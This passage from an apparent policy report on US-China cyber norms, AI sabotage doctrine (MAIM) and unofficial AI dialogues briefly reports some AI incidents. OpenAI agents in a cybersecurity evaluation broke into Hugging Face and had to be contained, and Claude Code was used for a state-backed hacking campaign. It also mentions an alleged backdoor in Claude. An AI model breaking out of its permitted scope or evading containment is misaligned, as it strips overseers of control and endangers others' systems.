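An official doctrine of disruption therefore did not prevent agreement on a text. This is better evidence than the survival of the US-China talks in September 2026, because "defend forward" was government policy rather than a think tank's suggestion. Nor does the 2017 failure suggest that the absence of such a doctrine would have been enough to secure agreement. Two of the five expert groups that had finished by early 2021 failed to produce a consensus report, both before the Pentagon announced the doctrine.

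But governments gave up little by accepting the 2021 texts, which were voluntary and mostly repeated what the same governments had accepted in 2015. Neither country had to let anyone inspect its networks. The American doctrine was also narrower than a threat to sabotage AI. A country could in principle avoid disruption by calling off its hackers, whereas under MAIM it would have to limit its own research.

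The doctrine may also have kept governments from agreeing on new norms, an effect that can't be seen from the order of events. The number of norms has stayed at eleven since 2015, and governments that trusted each other more might have added some. But they also have other reasons not to. At the July 2026 session, the Pacific Islands Forum argued that many countries still lacked the means to carry out the existing norms and should do that before adding more.

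### Volt Typhoon and the National Time Service Center

Governments have agreed on cyber norms more readily than they have followed them. Since 2023, Microsoft and American agencies have described a campaign called Volt Typhoon, in which Chinese state hackers broke into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators. The hackers seemed more interested in keeping their access than in stealing information, and the agencies took this as preparation for disrupting those services in a war. China denies responsibility.

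In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security similarly accused the NSA of infiltrating the National Time Service Center, which keeps the standard time that Chinese banks, power grids and telephone networks rely on. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian repeated the charge on August 27, 2026, the day CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*. Lin said the United States was putting capabilities in place for possible large-scale destructive operations and had never responded to the accusation. The day before, American authorities had announced the seizure of internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers used against American infrastructure.

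Neither government has publicly shown that the other caused physical damage in these cases, which matters because norm (f) concerns damage and disruption. A state can gain the ability to shut down a rival's power grid and still claim to have complied with the norm. The same gap would allow much of what MAIM requires in peacetime, since intelligence services would have to get into AI projects' networks long before they were ordered to disrupt the projects.

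This record gives MAIM some support. As far as the public knows, neither country has used its access to destroy anything in the other, which is what deterrence would predict. But if the accusations are true, the two countries have been vulnerable to each other for years, and this has not led them to accept inspections or verified limits on cyber weapons. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, suggested one reason in 2018. According to The Hill's *NSA official*, he said that members of Congress responded to foreign intrusions by pounding the table and asking why the agency wasn't doing more, never by asking whether the United States should scale back its own cyber programs.

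Chinese officials ignored the CNAS report in public, but they do complain about official cyber policy. Two months after the White House published its 2026 strategy, Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's cyber coordinator, told a conference in Geneva that combining AI with offensive national strategies would significantly raise the risk of conflict (*Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*, 2026). He also accused "a certain country" of breaking the taboo on cyberwarfare by openly claiming to have damaged other countries' infrastructure, probably referring to American operations in Venezuela or Iran. Wang still said China was open to cyber talks with the United States, and Lin called for dialogue in August. China can therefore protest against an official doctrine and still be willing to negotiate.

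Hackers already target AI companies. Feng quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who says that NightEagle, a group the expert traces to the United States, has pursued Chinese AI and chip developers, mainly to steal information. Monitoring of the group began in 2023. Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty targets. The tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Just Security. Both cases are alleged espionage rather than sabotage, but a developer who finds an intruder may not know whether to expect theft or sabotage, since someone who can copy a model's files may also be able to alter them.

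### The 2015 agreement on commercial espionage

The best evidence that pressure can produce a cyber agreement comes from the months before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against people and companies that profited from cyber theft, and newspapers reported that summer that the administration was preparing to use them against China. Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" on September 16, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

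Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first Washington summit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. On September 25 the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists other commitments, including a hotline, ministerial talks twice a year and timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The two governments also welcomed the UN experts' new report.

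The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Washington accepted that all states hack for national security and objected only to hacking that helped companies compete. This distinction let both countries' intelligence services keep working, but it was blurry for defense contractors and for technology with both military and civilian uses. A pledge not to steal AI models would have the same weakness, because almost any advanced model has military uses.

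FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tested whether Chinese hacking had changed. The American security company tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organizations. Segal and Laskai read the count as falling from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

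| Possible cause of the fall | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Break-ins remained low in the months afterward | Most of the decline came earlier |
| American pressure | The decline began around the time of the indictments | Other changes happened at the same time |
| Xi's reforms | Xi was centralizing military hacking and fighting corruption | Xi created the new cyber force only at the end of 2015 |
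| Better concealment | Hackers from China's civilian intelligence service were more skilled | Nobody can count the break-ins that investigators missed |

FireEye thinks Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure all contributed to the fall in Chinese break-ins. The most dramatic drop came shortly before Xi's visit, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*. Beijing may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. If that timing is right, the prospect of an agreement or of sanctions may have mattered more than the agreement itself.

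The hacking never stopped completely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, though FireEye did not observe any theft.

By November 2018 Joyce was saying that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, although he said the agreement had had "a marked effect" on Chinese behavior. The US Trade Representative reported that month that attacks on American networks had increased since the spring, according to MeriTalk. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have moved its hacking from easily detected military units to its more skilled civilian intelligence service. Or Beijing may have lost its reason to comply when the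 Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The Pentagon's new doctrine is a less likely cause, since American prosecutors and security companies were describing new Chinese hacking before September 2018.

The agreement supports strategists who say that Beijing negotiates under pressure. But China faced a threat of sanctions, which it could avoid by promising to stop one practice, without weakening its armed forces or giving up a technology. If the threat were instead to sabotage any project that approaches superintelligence, China could avoid it only by giving up such projects. Ferren also thinks that changing Beijing's behavior would take penalties outside cyberspace, such as sanctions or export controls.

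The closest equivalent in AI would be a deal on distillation. American companies can look for suspicious accounts on their own servers, much as hacked companies and FireEye could look for intruders without inspecting anything in China. Sanctions like those proposed in Just Security could supply the pressure. Judging by the relapse, such a deal might last only while Beijing valued the wider relationship, and Chinese companies might respond by hiding their accounts better.

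### The permanent UN forum

Meyer (2026) explains in *Global Cyber Security* that UN members agreed on July 11, 2025, to create a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the first of its kind. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean calls the consensus a significant breakthrough but complains that negotiators weakened the language on carrying out the norms.

Members of the forum, known as the Global Mechanism, could not agree on an agenda at its organizational session in March 2026, and the United States reserved its position, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. They adopted a compromise agenda when they met again from July 20 to 24. Because the forum makes every decision by consensus, as the chair reminded delegates (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026), either Washington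 or Beijing can block a new norm.

Members want different things from the forum. Russia is pushing for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information-security association. China wants one of the forum's two specialist groups to discuss how AI affects cybersecurity. Those groups meet for the first time from December 7 to 11, 2026.

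The UN talks have also produced a global directory of officials whom governments can contact after a cyber incident. The United States and China could likewise name contacts for their new AI channel without revealing anything about either country's AI projects.

### Could a norm protect AI response teams?

UN cyber norm (k) protects the specialists who stop computer attacks and repair the damage, as Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* explains. It bans states from attacking these response teams and from using them for hacking. Each ban makes the other easier to accept, because a government has less reason to spare a team it suspects of being a cover for hackers.

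A similar norm for AI could protect the people and systems that contain an escaped model, investigate an AI accident or warn other countries about one. A state would lose little by not attacking them, since they don't make a rival's AI more powerful. Its restraint might also protect its own networks, because a model that they fail to contain could spread there.

Two existing proposals come close, but neither singles out AI safety or response teams. Researchers writing in Just Security recommend that states affirm that the norms on critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply to autonomous cyber agents, and promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems. This would restrict AI as a weapon rather than protect the people who deal with AI failures, as a norm for response teams would. Mazarr's proposed pledge would cover attacks on AI progress in general.

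A broad norm protecting "AI safety teams" would be difficult to apply. Governments can publish a list of their emergency response teams, but many AI safety researchers work inside companies, on the same computers as the models that a saboteur would want to disable. A developer could also shield a training project by calling it safety research. Safety testing can be dangerous as well. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. If they had attacked a government's networks, that government probably would not have treated the evaluation as protected safety work.

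A narrower norm could protect only the offices that send warnings and the systems developers use to monitor a model or shut it down. MAIM's supporters would have good reason to accept it. They fear a rival might lose control of its AI, and disabling the shutdown system would make that more likely. But critics of sabotage doctrines would still worry, because data centers would remain targets.

Governments might not need a new UN text for some of this. If they authorized their existing computer emergency response teams to handle AI incidents, norm (k) would already apply. The United States and China could confirm that understanding when they write the rules for their incident channel, just as Obama and Xi endorsed the UN experts' report in 2015. It is harder to say whether they would respect it. There is little public evidence of how well states have obeyed norm (k), partly because a response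 team that finds foreign hackers in its own systems may prefer not to announce it.

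## What unofficial US-China dialogues have achieved

American and Chinese officials would have to talk about attacks on AI before they could agree to protect AI response teams, and they have avoided doing so in public. Participants in unofficial (Track II) talks can raise the subject more freely. They have held US-China talks on AI since 2019, but their published accounts do not show them discussing whether one country might sabotage the other's AI projects.

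### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, at a security conference in Beijing, researchers from Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about regular talks on AI and national security. The two sides first met that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalls in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that trust was very low at the time. The founders feared that each country would build up its military AI because it misunderstood what the other was doing.

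Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, later led the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts. The two teams meet in third countries, and met online during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

The participants published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped them speak freely. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the dangers, which matters because a country that thinks its rival doesn't understand them may cut corners on safety too.

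Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote crisis scenarios for the group. She deliberately did not say which country had caused the accident, and in some games Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

The dialogue became harder when relations worsened. Xiao Qian, a founding participant, says that more American sanctions made meetings more difficult. The work on definitions was affected least. Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, recalls that the two teams could still compare what they meant by terms such as "meaningful human control" when more substantive discussion had become difficult. The teams published a joint glossary in August 2024.

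R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher who has taken part in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it rests on mutual interest rather than trust. He says governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of it and can adopt or ignore its ideas. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, adds that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and that progress then comes in sudden steps.

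The participants also publish pairs of essays in which Americans and Chinese respond to each other. One pair, *AI risks from non-state actors*, covers criminals and terrorists. Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency channels between the two governments. Zheng Lefeng, writing for the Chinese side, largely agrees and says the aim would be to keep dangerous abilities from third parties without constraining either country's AI. Another pair, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, covers acceptable military uses of AI.

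### The scientists' declarations

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and governance experts from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in 2023, and the nonprofit Safe AI Forum organizes them. Each meeting has ended in a joint statement. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* for the first four meetings and on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) for the fifth.

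| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
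| Shanghai, July 2025 | Stricter testing for deceptive behavior, and verifiable limits on what AI may do |
| London, 2026 | Coordinated prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse that AI makes possible |

The ban on self-improving AI in the Beijing statement is close to MAIM's threshold for sabotage, but the two groups would respond differently to the same event. In the Venice statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists suggest enforcing standards through measures such as denying market access to violators.

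Dan Hendrycks and Fu Ying both signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, four months after Hendrycks published the MAIM proposal as its lead author. A well-known advocate of threatening sabotage could therefore still sign a statement alongside senior Chinese figures. There is no public record of whether any of them asked him about MAIM.

Signing such statements has not visibly changed what companies do. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing statement in 2024, yet his company now hopes to build a model that trains itself. That plan could be compatible with the statement if people approve each step, but it shows how much such a statement still allows.

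### Talks involving companies

In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. These private meetings preceded the MAIM proposal and OpenAI's and Anthropic's public accusations that Chinese developers had carried out large-scale distillation.

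Company employees also take part in broader forums. Li Hang of ByteDance signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed those in Venice and Shanghai. A separate dialogue on the digital economy, which includes industry members, met for the eighth time in October 2025. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the dialogue's members discussed semiconductors, so at least one unofficial forum has dealt with a main target of American efforts to deny China technology.

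Companies can also help each other without meeting. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face. Xiao treats this as evidence that countries need each other when AI fails. But anyone can download an open model, so Zhipu didn't have to agree to help.

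### The silence about sabotage

None of the published accounts of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue mentions a state attacking another state's AI projects. That includes the 2025 webinar, Edelman's interview, the essays on non-state actors and the collection that Xiao and colleagues published in June 2026. When the participants write about attacks, they mean attacks carried out with AI, or accidents that look like attacks. The same is true of the organizers' and Tsinghua's accounts of the IDAIS meetings.

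A few passages come close to discussing sabotage of a rival's AI. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubts that efforts to stop terrorists will be enough if the major powers use advanced technology against each other. Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that a crisis channel should help governments find out whether an AI anomaly is real or faked, and whether it is local or spreading. Officials would quickly exchange a few details, such as when the anomaly began, which sector it affected and how confident they were about who caused it. Qi doesn't discuss sabotage, but investigators who suspected it would need the same information.

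The meetings are private, so the participants may have discussed sabotage and chosen not to publish anything about it. Or they may consider MAIM unimportant. Xiao's essay appeared on September 3, 2026, the day Stokes spoke about intelligence for strikes, so Xiao could not have responded to those remarks. But the MAIM proposal was already eighteen months old, and Xiao's examples of growing distrust are milder. They include American restrictions on Chinese robots, threatened sanctions, and an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude that led Alibaba to ban it internally.

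The dialogue's design may also keep sabotage off the agenda. Schneider says she could have designed games about competition but chose ones about dangers the two countries share. Neither country wants an AI accident to start a war, so both teams can try to prevent one. But if one country wanted to sabotage the other's AI, players on a mixed team would no longer have a common goal. This choice has probably helped the dialogue last, but seven years of meetings therefore provide little evidence of how the two sides would handle a subject on which their interests conflict.

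### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, consider this the most significant result of official US-China contacts on AI up to that point. Unofficial dialogues receive credit for this agreement more often than for any other result.

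Kahl said that the Brookings-Tsinghua group had already agreed on the principle, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the talks, went further and said the progress came from the glossary. The glossary appeared three months before the Lima meeting, which is consistent with his claim.

But the official accounts of that meeting do not mention the dialogue. The United States had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in decisions about nuclear use, so nobody had to persuade Washington. The dialogue could have mattered mainly by helping to persuade Beijing or by finding words that both governments could accept. That is plausible, because Tsinghua's center also does research for China's foreign ministry. Proving it would take Chinese documents showing that officials used the group's work, and none seem to be public.

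The agreement was a small step, even if the dialogues deserve full credit for it. Zheng, a member of the Chinese delegation, calls it "largely symbolic". Neither country had said it wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and the agreement gave neither side a way to check the other's systems.

### Other claims of influence

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 are evidence that the unofficial dialogues had not strongly influenced officials. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had been meeting for more than four years by then, but Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

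Unofficial talks may have done more to get the Geneva meeting onto the leaders' agenda. DefenseScoop (2024), reporting on another Track II meeting, held in Thailand, quotes a speaker who thought AI probably would not have been among the results of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit without unofficial talks. This is one person's guess, and it's hard to check.

The case that unofficial dialogues influenced the 2026 talks is similar. In the essays on non-state actors, Zheng urged the two governments to revive their dialogue and Chan proposed an emergency channel. Both later happened, but many others wanted the same. According to aisafetychina, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for new official talks at Davos in January. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that worry about AI also grew in both capitals after Anthropic announced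 its Mythos model in April.

The governments have so far agreed to only one of Chan's three proposals, the emergency channel. If a group makes many reasonable suggestions, governments will adopt some of them even if no official reads them. The ignored proposals are therefore as informative about a dialogue's influence as the adopted ones, but participants seldom list those that were ignored.

Scientists have had direct access to Chinese leaders. IDAIS says its members met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that in 2024 the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the proposed ban. aisafetychina's *Special Edition* also reports private meetings in China with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement.

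In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of commentary, doubts that Xi meant loss of control in the sense that safety researchers do. Chinese leaders may be thinking more broadly about preserving human judgment and power.

Chan thinks official approval matters most now. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "green light from the top" lets people in China start talking. If he is right, official decisions also affect unofficial talks, which can achieve more once the governments have decided to meet.

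### Pugwash and the lapsed nuclear dialogues

Supporters of unofficial diplomacy often cite the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested monitoring a nuclear test ban with sealed, unmanned seismic stations. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections to add, so their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

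This is better evidence of influence than anything from the AI dialogues. The scientists made a specific technical proposal, and a head of government offered a version of it within months. The proposal also addressed the transparency-security trade-off, because a sealed box would reveal less than a team of foreign inspectors. But the Soviet scientists may have been testing an idea their government already liked. In that case, Pugwash would have carried a message between governments rather than persuaded one of them, which would still have been useful.

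Unofficial dialogues can lapse easily. Reuters reported in June 2024 that American and Chinese experts had held nuclear talks for about two decades when the first Trump administration withdrew funding in 2019. The experts did not discuss nuclear weapons in detail again until they met in Shanghai in March 2024. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue relies on private foundations, so an American administration could not end it by cutting a grant, but either government could still make it hard for experts to travel.

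According to Reuters, the Chinese participants in Shanghai said China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan. If an official had said this, it could have weakened China's deterrence or created a commitment that Washington would later quote. The American participants could not rely on the assurance, but they learned how well-informed Chinese experts thought about the question. A discussion of AI sabotage could be useful in the same way.

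### Can the participants be believed?

Critics argue that Chinese participants are not independent. Xiao and colleagues say openly that their center does research commissioned by several ministries. A Chinese scholar who contradicted official policy at a meeting with Americans might also get into trouble at home.

The talks would be less useful if the participants were completely independent of their governments, because ideas have to reach officials to have any effect. The American participants are not entirely detached from government, since Kahl and Hass both used to work in it. The Chinese participants disagree with each other in public about whether current methods will lead to AGI, and Xiao has criticized Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the official dialogue, so they do not simply repeat an official line. Their statements are best read as evidence of what Beijing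 will tolerate, which is weaker than evidence of what it will do.

The participants are also self-selected. People who consider talks with the other country useless or dangerous rarely attend them for seven years, so agreement among participants is weak evidence of how Chinese generals or American hawks would react to the same idea. China-US Focus criticizes the AI dialogues for relying on foreign-policy and military experts and including too few scientists and people from industry. Camp and Bachman make a similar recommendation and suggest that American national laboratories, including their employer, Sandia, should help.

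That criticism applies less to IDAIS because its members are mostly scientists. But they tend to be scientists who already worry about catastrophic risks, so IDAIS has its own selection problem. Hendrycks's signature shows that IDAIS does not exclude people who favor threatening sabotage.

The complaint that participants report successes and not failures is harder to answer. They have an incentive to do this because funders and governments want results. Hass admits that some meetings produced nothing, and Xiao has called the progress limited, but confidentiality keeps outsiders from counting the failures. The organizers could deposit a dated list of their proposals with a library, to be opened after ten years. Historians could then see how many the governments adopted, and no one would have had to defend the unpopular ones at the time.

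### Could these forums discuss sabotage?

Schneider recalls that the organizers wondered whether participants were ready for an early scenario that combined AI with nuclear weapons, and found that they were. A scenario about sabotage would be less extreme but more awkward, because one of the governments might really be planning it.

Suspicion of spying would be a serious obstacle to dialogue. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said that talks let Washington see where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing. According to Chow, she warned that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was defending dialogue to an American audience, but a Chinese security official could quote her as a reason to forbid it. Xiao already worries that researchers who attend such meetings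 may have trouble traveling afterward.

Participants also could not make believable promises. A retired general who denied that his country had a plan to disable foreign data centers might not know of one, and would have reason to lie if he did. Even a sincere denial would not bind the people now in charge.

Unofficial dialogues could still prepare ideas for officials. Xiao proposes that the two governments identify protected kinds of infrastructure and write voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. An unofficial group could discuss whether this protection should cover AI data centers or only the systems that shut down a dangerous model. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), whose text appears in British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration*, similarly calls on states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems. The scientists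 who signed it could ask for this without accusing any country of planning such an operation.

A war game could also provide some of the missing evidence about sabotage doctrines. Suppose a large training run fails in an unnamed country, and several groups of American and Chinese players have to decide what that country should tell its rival. Only half of the groups learn beforehand that the rival has published a sabotage doctrine. If those groups shared much less information than the others, the critics' argument would gain support. If they used the incident channel sooner, the result would support those who think fear makes communication more valuable. The organizers would have to repeat the game many times, because a few small groups could easily differ by chance. Even then, retired officials in a game may not behave as a government would.
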